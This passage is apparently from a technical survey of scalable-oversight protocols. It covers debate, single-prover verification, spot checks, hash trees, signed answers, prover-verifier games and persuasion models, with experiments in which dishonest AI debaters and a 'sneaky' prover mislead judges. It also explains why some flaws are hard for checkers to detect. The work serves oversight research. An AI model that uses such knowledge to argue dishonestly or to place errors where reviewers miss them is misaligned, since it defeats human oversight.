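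Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural. They argue that if each step relies on imprecise human judgement, one should distrust a conclusion that depends on every step being right. This is persuasive for a review of scientific evidence, where a few bad studies should not change the result, but less so for a legal contract, a standard example in this field. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose contracts and laws partly because a single misplaced comma in one can cost millions of dollars. The claim "no clause contains a serious mistake" is false if even one clause contains such a mistake, however many others are sound, so its sensitivity is as high as the number of clauses.

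Alice can sometimes make a fragile argument more robust by adding evidence. For a software change, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that she supply enough tests to show that the code is probably correct, even if Bob doubts each individual test. This works only if the tests do not all miss the same bug. For mathematics, where one bad step invalidates a proof, they suggest requiring proofs in Lean and using debate only for the less exact sub-claims. They leave open how many practical questions have stable arguments.

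### A lower bound for any protocol

A cleverer Bob might seem able to do better than random sampling, but Li and colleagues prove that he cannot do much better if human judgement is a black box. They treat Bob and the judge as one *checker* that sees the whole tree of sub-claims and may question Alice as much as it likes. The checker can learn about human judgement only by asking for the answers at particular leaves, and every leaf asks a different question. If every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker with an error probability of at most ε, where ε is below one half, needs at least

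m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d

queries. For ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 1%, this is 1,004 queries. The sampling protocol needs about 4,700 for the same error, so it is within a factor of five of the best possible.

The proof reverses the sampling argument to show that some flaws are hard to find. The whole tree is one large rule for combining its leaves, and its fractional block sensitivity, R, is at least ρ^d. Suppose we choose a sensitive block of leaves at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights w_B in the first linear program. The weights add up to R, and the blocks that contain any one leaf have a total weight of at most 1, so each leaf has at most a 1/R chance of being in the chosen block. A checker that makes m queries therefore has at most an m/R chance of querying a leaf in that block. This means the checker queries at least one specific block with probability m/R or less. Changing the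 answers in that block would make the conclusion false, but the checker could not detect the change until it queried one of them.

This means that more rounds of argument, a better way for Bob to choose sub-claims, or closer questioning of Alice would not help. At an error rate of 1%, the tree in which everything must hold would require at least 9.3 billion queries for its 9.5 billion leaves.

The lower bound counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge makes a single query. In the model, Bob makes a query to human judgement whenever he predicts what a person would say about a step. A protocol can therefore shift queries from the judge to Bob, but it cannot reduce their combined number below the bound.

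The bound also applies to a particular way of splitting up a claim, and another way may need far fewer checks. Searching for factors interval by interval is an impractical way to show that a large number is prime, but the Miller–Rabin test settles the question quickly. The difficulty therefore depends partly on which argument Alice chooses, and the rules give an honest Alice a reason to look for a robust one.

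Leaves whose answers depend on each other may also take fewer queries to check. If all the leaves are the same question, for example, one query checks them all. More generally, a checker with some knowledge of how human judgement works could do better than one that can only ask for answers. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt the classical protocols that look inside a computation, because this would mean reading the "code" behind a person's opinions. They see more hope in a weaker assumption about the black box, or in a protocol that exploits Alice's computational limits.

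### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

All these guarantees assume that the debaters play well, which training may not achieve. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small open models from Meta's Llama family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, to play the prover-estimator game. The models debated multiple-choice questions from the QuALITY dataset, which are about passages that are often several thousand words long. Stronger language models took the place of the human judge at the end of each debate, and a majority vote of several checks decided the verdict.

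The prover and the estimator started as copies of the same model. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every training round to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. They updated the prover with reinforcement learning, but only every fifth round, so that the estimator had time to respond to it, as the theory requires. Training ran for up to about 100 rounds, and for 120 with the largest model, which took four days.

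Neither player improved reliably. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the quality of its probabilities varied widely from round to round. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, or close to zero for the larger models. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave each a probability near 50% even though it was given the passage.

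Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what a model can learn from them through reinforcement learning, and they describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale. Their measurements also fit a simpler explanation, that the model was too weak for the task. The 1-billion-parameter prover hardly changed during training, so it had barely begun to learn the game and had not settled into a dishonest strategy. A model that cannot split a claim into relevant parts will produce a noisy reward signal under almost any protocol. Guan and Hou acknowledge that the models were small and the debates shallow, and that they did not test hidden flaws directly. They do not think the result refutes the theory.

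The sampling protocol would remove one of these difficulties, because Bob computes his probabilities from the structure of the argument and need not learn how likely each sub-claim is to be true. It would still depend on Alice to produce sub-claims relevant to her conclusion. Guan and Hou propose working on that before any further joint training, by collecting coherent sub-claims from an untrained model and training the estimator on them alone. They would test the players on deep arguments with deliberately hidden flaws only after both could learn reliably.

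## Checking a single prover without an opponent

Debate needs two capable models, one of which must be able and willing to expose the other. A protocol with a single prover would avoid this requirement. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that a judge limited to polynomial time can decide by questioning one untrusted prover. So one prover is enough for everything that perfectly played debate can decide, provided the judge may ask random questions.

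Shamir's protocol requires the judge to have the computation written out so that it can be turned into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "A and B" becomes a × b, and "not A" becomes 1 − a. These formulas give the right answers for 0 and 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers. For example, "A and not B" becomes a(1 − b), which is −12 when a is 3 and b is 5. Such values have no meaning in logic, but they help the judge catch lies because two different formulas of this kind agree at only a small share of the possible values. A judge that picks values at random will therefore almost certainly catch a prover that misstates the result.

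Human judgement has no formula for Shamir's protocol to convert. A lawyer can say whether clause 14 contradicts clause 3, but the question has no answer for a fractional clause number such as 14.6. Shamir's protocol therefore does not work for every oracle, so it does not relativize. The halving argument for debate does relativize, because the debaters narrow their dispute to a single step without looking inside any step, and if that step is a question to the oracle, the judge asks it. Chen and colleagues describe a second prover as one way to recover relativization.

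### Why one false answer can go unnoticed

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no single-prover protocol can avoid the problem for every computation. "ROM" stands for the random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are independent coin flips, fixed in advance. If a computation takes t steps, each of which may query the oracle, the judge in general needs a number of queries proportional to t. This holds even if the judge asks more rounds of questions or the prover has limited computing power.

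To see why, take a computation that makes 1,000 yes-or-no queries to an oracle and accepts if the number of "yes" answers is even. Suppose the number is odd, so the claim that the computation accepts is false. A dishonest prover picks one query at random, pretends that the oracle gave the opposite answer, and otherwise behaves as an honest prover would. If the oracle had given that answer, the claim would be true and the judge would have to accept it. The judge can tell the two situations apart only by making that query, and a judge who makes m queries has at most an m/1,000 chance of doing so. The judge therefore accepts the false claim with probability at least 1 − γ − m/1,000, where γ is the permitted chance of rejecting a true claim. If both kinds of error must stay below 5%, the judge has to make at least 900 of the 1,000 queries.

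Like the lower bound for debate, the theorem applies to protocols that treat human judgement as a black box. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) lists three ways around the limit: an honest opponent, as in debate; a computation that can tolerate some false answers; and an oracle that signs its answers.

### Spot checks

Chen and colleagues call a computation *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. (Its fractional block sensitivity is then at most 1/ε.) Suppose a model reports how an expert would judge 10,000 studies and claims that most of them support a treatment. Its record shows 5,500 in favour. If the true number is 5,000 or fewer, at least 500 of the recorded answers are false, or 5%. The judge picks 60 entries at random and asks the expert about each. The chance that all 60 are true is at most

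0.95^60 ≈ 0.046,

so the judge misses the fraud less than 5% of the time. The same 60 checks would be enough for ten million studies, because only the proportion of false answers matters.

| Share of answers that must be false | Checks to miss under 5% of frauds | Checks to miss under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

As with the 99 papers in the previous section, a close result gets no such protection. Computations in which later questions depend on earlier answers can also be fragile. If the first question is which country's law governs a contract, a false answer to it may misdirect the whole review, even if every later answer is true.

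### Fixing the record before the checks

A spot check fails if the prover can wait to see which entries the judge will inspect, because it could then give true answers for those 60 and false ones everywhere else. Chen and colleagues prevent this with a *hash tree*. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and if the function is good, nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint. The prover computes a fingerprint for each question and answer, then one for each pair of fingerprints, and so on until a single fingerprint, the root, represents the whole record.

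The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The prover sends the root to the judge, which commits it to one record.
2. The prover shows that it knows a full record matching this root, and that the computation accepts when it uses the answers in that record. It does this with a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, which needs only a short exchange. Since the answers are now written down, this part is an ordinary computation with no oracle.
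3. The judge picks entries at random, and the prover reveals them. With each entry it sends the neighbouring fingerprints on the way up to the root, about 14 of them for 10,000 entries. The judge recomputes the root and rejects if it has changed.
4. The judge puts the revealed questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

To alter an entry after the first step, the prover would have to find a second piece of data with the same fingerprint. The protocol therefore has *computational soundness*, meaning it holds against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give versions with *statistical soundness*, which hold against every prover. These versions replace the hash tree with checksums from error-correcting codes, but they need many more rounds, and the judge's computing time grows with the number of answers in the record.

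### An oracle with algebraic structure

If the oracle O is a low-degree polynomial, the judge needs only one query and the computation need not be robust. The prover numbers its questions and encodes them in a polynomial G, so that G(7) is the seventh question. It encodes the answers in another polynomial, F, and commits to both. If the answers are true, F(z) equals O(G(z)) for every z. The judge picks a random number u, gets G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and queries the oracle at G(u).

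One false answer makes F a different polynomial from O(G(z)), and two different polynomials agree at no more points than their degree. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, they agree at no more than 100 million points. If the judge chooses u at random from 2^128 numbers, the chance of hitting one of those points is at most about 3 in 10^31. The trick from the impossibility proof fails here because changing a low-degree polynomial at one point also changes it elsewhere.

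Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, Chen and colleagues obtain these results:

| Setting | Oracle queries by the judge | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions fixed in advance | 1/ε | Statistical |
| Robust, questions depend on earlier answers in d stages | d/ε | Statistical |
| Robust, with a hash tree | 1/ε | Computational |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | Computational |

The single query in the last row is usually not a real question, since u is almost never the number of a real question. A database can still answer it, because there is a standard way to extend any table of values to a polynomial. But someone trustworthy has to compute the extended values, which can mean processing the whole table. A person cannot answer such a query, so this result does little for human judgement. Chen and colleagues regard it as a first step towards oracles that a simple model could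 learn.

### Certificates and signed answers

In the hash-tree protocol, the judge has to reply to the prover after receiving the root. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, remove this exchange for robust computations that use limited memory. The checks are chosen during setup and hidden in a secret key, so the prover has to write its proof without knowing which answers the judge will test. The prover can also update the proof after each step without keeping the history, which suits an AI system that works through a long conversation.

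Only someone with the key can check such a proof. Goldwasser and Kalai show that a public version is impossible in general if the verifier makes no random choices, asks few questions and relies on a short set of public parameters. This is true even for a simple majority vote.

Digital signatures remove the secrecy and the need for robustness. If the oracle signs each answer together with its question, a prover cannot invent an answer without forging a signature. The verifier then needs no oracle queries, even when one answer could change the result. Chiesa and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could sign its test results and a physician could sign individual judgements about a patient. They also prove that, without signatures, a verifier cannot in general check such claims without learning the confidential data behind them. For example, asking a laboratory whether a secret molecule binds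 to its target reveals the molecule.

Signatures do not make human judgement less expensive. A model can predict what a lawyer would say about 10,000 clauses, but it cannot sign for the lawyer. The lawyer would have to answer all 10,000 questions, which is the work that scalable oversight is meant to avoid. Signed answers are more useful when the database, laboratory or expert has to answer every question anyway.

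### Training models to write checkable answers

The designers specify the checks in all these protocols, but in a *prover-verifier game* the verifier is a model that learns what to look for by playing against a prover. Anil and colleagues introduced these games in 2021 for yes-or-no problems. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues applied them to school mathematics, where the prover also had to find the answer. Human raters with little time found the resulting solutions easier to check, but the prover solved 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the *legibility tax*.

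Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, attribute the tax partly to asking one model to do two jobs. They first train a *solver* to get the right answer, then freeze it and train a *translator* to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier can check them. The translator also plays a "sneaky" role, in which it sees the correct answer and tries to persuade the verifier of a wrong one. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

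| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. But a translator that copied the solver's text word for word would do equally well on this measure. Kim and Lee did not test with people whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check, which is what matters, though they report that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured. The comparison may also exaggerate the tax, because their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which they acknowledge could have lowered its score.

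In theory, the game is at equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier accepts the translator's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect solution. Training had not reached an equilibrium after two rounds. The sneaky translator took longer to find convincing false proofs in the second round, but it still found them. Soundness requires a verifier to withstand every possible attack, but training tests it only against the attacks its opponent finds.

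### When a person does the checking

Zhang and colleagues analyse a person who questions a single model, as in consultancy, but who may count only certain checks as evidence. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does so. A false claim is sure to fail only if the check exposes it and the person makes no mistake, so its chance of passing is at most

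q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person keeps a score that starts at 1 and divides it by q̄ after each passed check. One failed check ends the review with a rejection. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim at or below δ, the person accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 5%. If the claim is false, the score's expected value never rises above 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This limit holds even if the model adapts its answers or the person stops early.

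Human mistakes can also cause true claims to be rejected. Let a be the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer. If the review needs K checks and there is time for all of them, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least (a × c)^K. More checks therefore weaken completeness, although they improve soundness.

Suppose the conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, and the organizer tests one at random in each round and carries out 90% of the checks correctly. Then q is 0.99, q̄ is 0.991, and the score reaches 20 only after 332 passed checks. Even if the model always answers adequately, the guaranteed chance that a valid schedule passes every check is 0.9^332, which is practically zero. To guarantee a 90% chance, the organizer could make at most about one mistake in 2,800 checks. A careful organizer who instead went through the list once would find any conflict within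 100 checks.

Smaller checks can help when each has a good chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking a claim that a matrix C is the product of A and B. A person can multiply A and B in full, or use a test devised by Rūsiņš Freivalds that takes far less arithmetic. In this test, the person picks a random column vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. A wrong C passes at most half the time.

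Zhang and colleagues compare one full multiplication with five Freivalds tests that together take the same effort. They assume that the person gets the full multiplication right 93.8% of the time and each test about 99.2%. The chance of accepting a wrong product is then at most 6.2% for the full multiplication and 3.3% for the five tests, so only the five tests meet a 5% limit. This result depends on the assumed figures, and the full multiplication would also meet the limit if it were half as demanding as they assume.

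The conference organizer may pursue suspicious answers, but the guarantees also require random checks with a probability fixed in advance. Only these random checks have a guaranteed chance of exposing a conflict. The value of c is the hardest condition to justify. It must hold at every point in the review, even against a model that gives accurate answers in a form designed to cause mistakes. An average success rate from a study of ordinary users would not establish this, and Zhang and colleagues have no data from human reviewers.

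They did run simulations in which a second language model replaced the person and chose its own challenges, with no prescribed checks. On 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 and accepted 32% of its wrong initial answers without revision, but only 25% of its right ones. In a stronger pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 and accepted 37% of the wrong initial answers and 73% of the right ones unrevised.

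## Choosing what to check when only a few claims can be checked

Random spot checks work well when a false claim requires many false entries. But some decisions rest on only two or three facts, and the judge may have time to verify just one. Economists treat choosing which fact to check as a design problem, in which the judge sets a rule in advance for what to check and when to accept, knowing that the prover will say whatever works best against that rule.

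Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) set out the basic model in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*. In one of their examples, an employer (the judge) is considering a candidate (the prover) who has worked in two similar jobs and knows how well each went. The employer wants to hire the candidate only if their average performance was good enough, but has time to interview just one of the two former employers. That interview reveals the truth about that job. The candidate wants the job regardless and can lie freely, since the worst that can happen is rejection. The best rule is the one that leads to the fewest wrong decisions.

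### The best threshold for one check

Suppose each job has a score equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and hiring is right if the two scores add up to at least 1. Half of all candidates then deserve to be hired. If the employer ignores what the candidate says, the best rule is to check one job and hire if its score is at least 1/2. This rule gives the wrong decision a quarter of the time. Asking for both scores and verifying one at random is no better, because an undeserving candidate can report one score truthfully, inflate the other until the total reaches 1, and be hired half the time.

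It works better to let the candidate choose which job to verify and to set a higher bar. The employer hires anyone who can show a score of at least z in either job. If z is between 1/2 and 1, this rule makes two kinds of error:

- **Wrong acceptances:** one score is at least z, but the total is below 1. On a square with the two scores as its axes, these cases form two right-angled triangles with short sides of length 1 − z. Their combined area is (1 − z)².
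- **Wrong rejections:** both scores are below z, but the total is at least 1. These cases form one triangle with short sides of length 2z − 1 and an area of (2z − 1)²/2.

The chance of a wrong decision is therefore

E(z) = (1 − z)² + (2z − 1)²/2.

Its derivative is 6z − 4, so the error is smallest at z = 2/3, where it equals 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6.

| Score the candidate must show | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Total error |
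|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.60 | 16% | 2% | 18% |
| 2/3 | 11.1% | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| 0.75 | 6.3% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| 0.90 | 1% | 32% | 33% |

Exactly half of the candidates whose better score is right at the threshold of 2/3 deserve the job, because their other score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2/3 and must be at least 1/3. If the threshold were lower, most of the candidates who only just cleared it would be undeserving.

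Under this rule, a candidate with scores of 0.7 and 0.1 gets the job, and one with 0.6 and 0.6 does not. The second candidate deserves it but cannot prove it, because a single score of 0.6 is compatible with a total well below 1. One in nine deserving candidates fails in this way, while two in nine undeserving ones succeed. These rates are averages over all candidates, so they are weaker than a soundness guarantee, because a particular undeserving candidate, such as the one with 0.7 and 0.1, can succeed every time. An employer who is more worried about bad hires can raise the required score, but will then turn away more candidates who deserve the job.

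### Why no other rule does better

A candidate with scores of 0.6 and 0.6 is deserving, but candidates with 0.6 and 0.3 or with 0.3 and 0.6 are not. The two undeserving candidates can say anything the deserving one says. If the employer then checks the first job, the deserving candidate looks the same as the one with 0.6 and 0.3. If the employer checks the second job, the deserving candidate looks the same as the one with 0.3 and 0.6. The employer must therefore either reject the deserving candidate or accept at least one of the others, so the error probabilities for the three candidates add up to at least 1, even if the employer chooses what to check at random.

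Glazer and Rubinstein call this the *L-principle*. To apply it to the whole square, they divide the square into 18 equal triangles and arrange nine of them in three groups, so that every point in a group belongs to one such trio of candidates. Each group therefore contributes at least 1/18 to the total error, which makes the total at least 3/18, or 1/6. The threshold rule is therefore the best possible.

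Random checks do help with some other problems. Suppose there are three yes-or-no qualities, all eight combinations are equally likely, and a candidate needs at least two of the three. The employer can ask the candidate to name two good qualities, then toss a coin to decide which one to check. Every deserving candidate passes, and a candidate with one good quality passes half the time, so the error is 3/16. Without the coin, the best rule has an error of 1/4.

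For some claims a single check is useless. If the claim is that two values are equal, and each has three equally likely possibilities, the employer can do no better than reject everyone, which is wrong a third of the time. When there are two aspects, the best rule is never wrong more often than this. If a share δ of candidates deserve the job, rejecting everyone is wrong with probability δ, and checking one randomly chosen aspect of the candidate's report is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these is never more than 1/3.

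The employer does not have to make a binding promise to follow the best rule. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the candidate has an optimal strategy against which the employer would choose to follow that rule anyway. But the two sides may instead settle into behavior that is worse for the judge. In *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025), a buyer can inspect one feature of a product. The seller names the best few features without saying how good they are, and the buyer inspects one of these and buys if it is good. At some prices, this helps the seller but leaves the buyer no better off than inspecting a feature at random. A judge who takes suggestions about where to look therefore has a reason to fix the standard for acceptance in advance.

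### When one check can reveal the whole truth

The minimum error of 1/6 depends on the candidate's goal, which is to win a yes-or-no decision. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) also allows only one check, but its candidate wants to make as good an impression as possible. For example, a firm can test a programmer's maths or coding, and the programmer wants the firm's estimate of the two skills combined to be high, perhaps because the salary depends on it. Here the firm can learn both skills exactly.

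The firm asks the candidate to choose the probability of getting the maths test. An honest candidate with maths skill x and coding skill y asks for x/(x + y). If the skills are 0.6 and 0.3, this is 2/3, so the firm infers that the candidate is twice as strong in maths as in coding. Whichever test the firm then draws, it can work out the other skill and the correct total of 0.9. A maths result of 0.6 implies 0.3 for coding, and a coding result of 0.3 implies 0.6 for maths.

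Suppose the candidate tries to exaggerate the coding skill by asking for a probability of 1/2, which implies that the two skills are equal. Half the time, the firm sees 0.6 in maths and estimates a total of 1.2. The other half, it sees 0.3 in coding and estimates 0.6. The average is still 0.9. For any request q strictly between 0 and 1, the expected estimate is

q × (x/q) + (1 − q) × (y/(1 − q)) = x + y.

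Lying therefore neither helps nor hurts the candidate. In a second version, the candidate states both skills, and the firm gives anyone it catches lying the lowest possible rating. A candidate with 0.6 and 0.3 who claims 0.6 and 0.6 gets credit for 1.2 half the time and for nothing otherwise. The average is 0.6, less than the 0.9 the candidate would get by being honest.

Whether this works depends on the candidate's payoff. Let V(a, b) be the payoff when the firm believes that the skills are a and b, with V(0, 0) = 0. Someone who has only the first skill can claim both and will pass if the firm tests the first, which happens with probability p. To deter this, p × V(a, b) must be no more than V(a, 0). To deter someone who has only the second skill, (1 − p) × V(a, b) must be no more than V(0, b). Adding the two conditions gives

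V(a, b) ≤ V(a, 0) + V(0, b).

Carroll and Egorov prove that with two skills, the firm can learn the whole truth exactly when this condition holds for every a and b. The table applies it to a claim of 0.6 for both skills.

| What the candidate's payoff depends on | V(0.6, 0.6) | V(0.6, 0) + V(0, 0.6) | Can one check reveal everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of the skills | 1.2 | 1.2 | Yes |
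| The better skill | 0.6 | 1.2 | Yes |
| The weaker skill | 0.6 | 0 | No |
| Getting a job that requires a total of at least 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

One check is enough when the skills can substitute for each other, but not when each is valuable mainly in combination with the other. The last row is Glazer and Rubinstein's problem. A debater is in a similar position if they are rewarded only for winning and their case requires two separate facts to be true. The judge won't accept the case if they believe only one of the facts, so the debater has a strong incentive to lie about the other.

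Carroll and Egorov also assume that the firm knows what the candidate wants and that the candidate knows both skills. The second assumption fails for an obfuscated argument, because even the prover does not know which of its sub-claims is false.

### One accurate check in the laboratory

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested Glazer and Rubinstein's model on 540 students. One player received two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and made a claim about both. The other acted as judge and earned a point for accepting a hand that totalled at least 11 or rejecting a lower one. With no check, the judges were right 52% of the time, slightly less than the 56% expected from rejecting every hand. When they could look at one card of their choice, they were right 78% of the time, close to the 81% expected in the theory's best equilibrium. When the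 required total was 9, being able to check one card raised their accuracy from 64% to 87%.

The judges did not choose their checks especially well. When a player claimed a good hand with two different cards, they checked the higher one only about 65% of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) calculated how often other rules would have been right about the same claims, with a required total of 11. Checking a card at random and accepting if the claim about it was true would have been right 79% of the time. Checking the higher claim and accepting only if it was true and the card was at least 7 would have been right 85% of the time. Under both rules, the judge rejects anyone who admits to a bad hand.

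A prover may also change what it says when checks become easier. In the model in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), each member of a large audience decides whether to fact-check, and the source makes less informative public statements when checking is easier.

### How a few checks made a debate judge worse

Checks can do harm even if the prover does not react to them. In April 2026, a researcher posted an experiment in which language models debated questions about three fictional continents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a page-long description of each continent, and a model generated 106 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers. The judge saw only their arguments, but could ask a third copy, the checker, whether the description supported an assertion. The checker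 was supposed to answer "yes", "no" if the text contradicted the assertion, or "not addressed".

There were 318 debates, three for each question. The judges saw the same transcripts whatever the number of checks, so any change came from the judging, not the arguments. One judge was another copy of the 70B model, and the other was the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

| Checks allowed | Dishonest wins, larger judge | Dishonest wins, smaller judge |
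|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% (39 debates) | Not tested |

The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks but incorrectly with them, and found two main causes. The first, a misleading "no" from the checker, accounted for about 60% of these cases with the larger judge. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but not whether there had been a dispute. The checker should have answered "not addressed" but answered "no", which made the honest debater look wrong about the payment.

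The second cause was a true but irrelevant "yes", which accounted for about 80% of the cases with the smaller judge. The judge confirmed a true statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's conclusion, although the statement did not support it. For example, in a debate about which of two states gained from a blockade, confirming that one still controlled the mountain passes would not settle the question.

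Neither problem could arise in the card game, because every check was accurate and each card counted towards the total in a known way. A judge that weighted the checker's answers correctly would do at least as well on average with them as without them, because it could always ignore them. The harm therefore came from how the judges chose their questions and interpreted the answers.

The larger judge's dishonest wins rose from 6 to 28 with one check, probably too large a rise to be chance, even though the debates shared questions and settings. But the judge was right in 312 of the 318 debates without checks, so checking could correct at most six verdicts and could reverse up to 312 correct ones. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about what checks would do where dishonest debaters usually win. The smaller judge's rise from 59 to 68 with one check could easily be chance. The absence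 of dishonest wins in 39 debates with 20 checks is also weak evidence of a recovery, since a true rate of 5.3% would produce that result about one time in eight.

All the debaters and judges were Llama models, well behind the best systems of 2026, and the dishonest debaters simply argued for the wrong answer as convincingly as they could. Manifund's *Testing failure modes of debate-style AI control schemes* proposes a follow-up with larger models, stronger dishonest arguments and a better checker. It attributes the misleading "no" answers largely to the checker's design and acknowledges that the whole effect may be an artefact of the experiment.

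## What happens when the judge makes mistakes

The Llama judges in that experiment misread evidence in consistent ways, and consistent mistakes need a different remedy from occasional ones. A *random error* is one that the judge would probably not repeat on a second reading. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority verdict of 11 readings is wrong about 1.2% of the time. A *systematic error* is one that the judge makes every time, for example by favouring the longer argument, so repeating the reading does not correct it.

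Adding more judges helps only if they do not make the same mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested panels of judges who had read a debate. With weighted voting, human panels went from 45.8% correct before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of language models did not become significantly more accurate, however their verdicts were combined, even with more judges.

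Systematic errors are also more dangerous than random ones because a debater can look for them. In recursive debate, the debaters choose which question reaches the judge, so a dishonest debater can steer towards a question that the judge gets wrong. Training can have the same effect without any intent to deceive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI agent's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

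### How a few false verdicts mislead a learner

In practice, debaters have to learn from the verdicts which arguments will convince the judge, but most theory of debate assumes they already know. Lechner and colleagues model repeated debate as *online learning*, in which a learner answers a long series of questions, gets feedback after each one, and tries to make as few mistakes as possible. In their model, each round is a debate in which the Responder disputes the Proposer's yes-or-no answer, and the feedback is the judge's verdict.

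A mistake is an answer that differs from the true one. The debaters never find out whether they have made one, because they see only the verdict, and even a judge who never errs can announce a false answer after a bad debate. If the judge is accurate, the true answer has a defence that survives every reply, but the Proposer may not have found it.

The debaters know what kinds of judge they might face, but not which one they have. In the main results, they cooperate as a single learner. The *debate learning dimension*, d, is the smallest number of mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee not to exceed when every verdict is accurate.

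Lechner and colleagues use a simple example to show the effect of false verdicts. A learner faces the same question repeatedly, and there are 4d possible arguments. If the true answer is "no", the judge always says "no". If it is "yes", exactly one argument convinces the judge, and the learner does not know which. Each debate has room for two arguments, so with d = 5 the learner can try all 20 in ten debates. If it answers "yes" in half of these debates and "no" in the other half, it makes five mistakes and then knows the answer.

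Now suppose that up to ten verdicts may be false, and the judge uses them to say "no" whenever the learner tries the winning argument. The learner cannot rule out an argument until it has failed 11 times, so it needs 20 × 11 / 2 = 110 debates to test them all. Both answers remain possible until the last debate, and whatever the learner says, it will be wrong at least half the time if one of them is correct. It can therefore make 55 mistakes instead of five. With k false verdicts, the number of mistakes in this example is d(k + 1).

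Lechner and colleagues prove that randomised strategies cannot avoid this growth, and that one such strategy keeps the expected number of mistakes to at most 16kd for any set of possible judges. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the true answer in all but k rounds, and the best known bound is

k + O(√(kL) + L),

where L measures how hard the subject is to learn. As k grows, the other terms matter less, and the learner's error rate approaches the share of false feedback. In debate it may never do so. If 1% of verdicts are false and d is 20, as many as 20% of the answers can be wrong. The damage is so large because most verdicts in the example carry little information. The learner hears "no" whenever it tries the wrong arguments, and a false verdict can hide the one result that would have settled the question.

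This is a worst case, in which an adversary sees the arguments before deciding which verdicts to falsify. But false verdicts at random times can also do harm out of proportion to their number. In another example, random arguments before an accurate judge lead to the true answer three times in four, so the learner can follow the majority of past verdicts and expect fewer than nine mistakes in total. If the judge instead gives the wrong answer in a random third of the rounds, the verdicts are correct 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the time, no better than coin tosses. The learner is then wrong half the time, however long it continues.

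The same model gives a reason to doubt that debaters should compete. Against a perfect Proposer, a Responder loses every round whatever it says, so it can never challenge anything and still get the best possible worst-case score. In one example, this leaves a false answer in place permanently a quarter of the time. Lechner and colleagues suggest scoring the Responder only on rounds it could have won. Even with that change, in another of their examples competing debaters are wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. This last result depends heavily on the worst-case standard, which allows a Proposer to keep guessing at an easy question after the verdicts have revealed its answer.

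### When people check an AI's answers

We can work out in theory how much damage wrong verdicts do, but we need experiments to learn how people come to give them. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people's tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe. They hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 hard two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received GPT-4's list of points to investigate.

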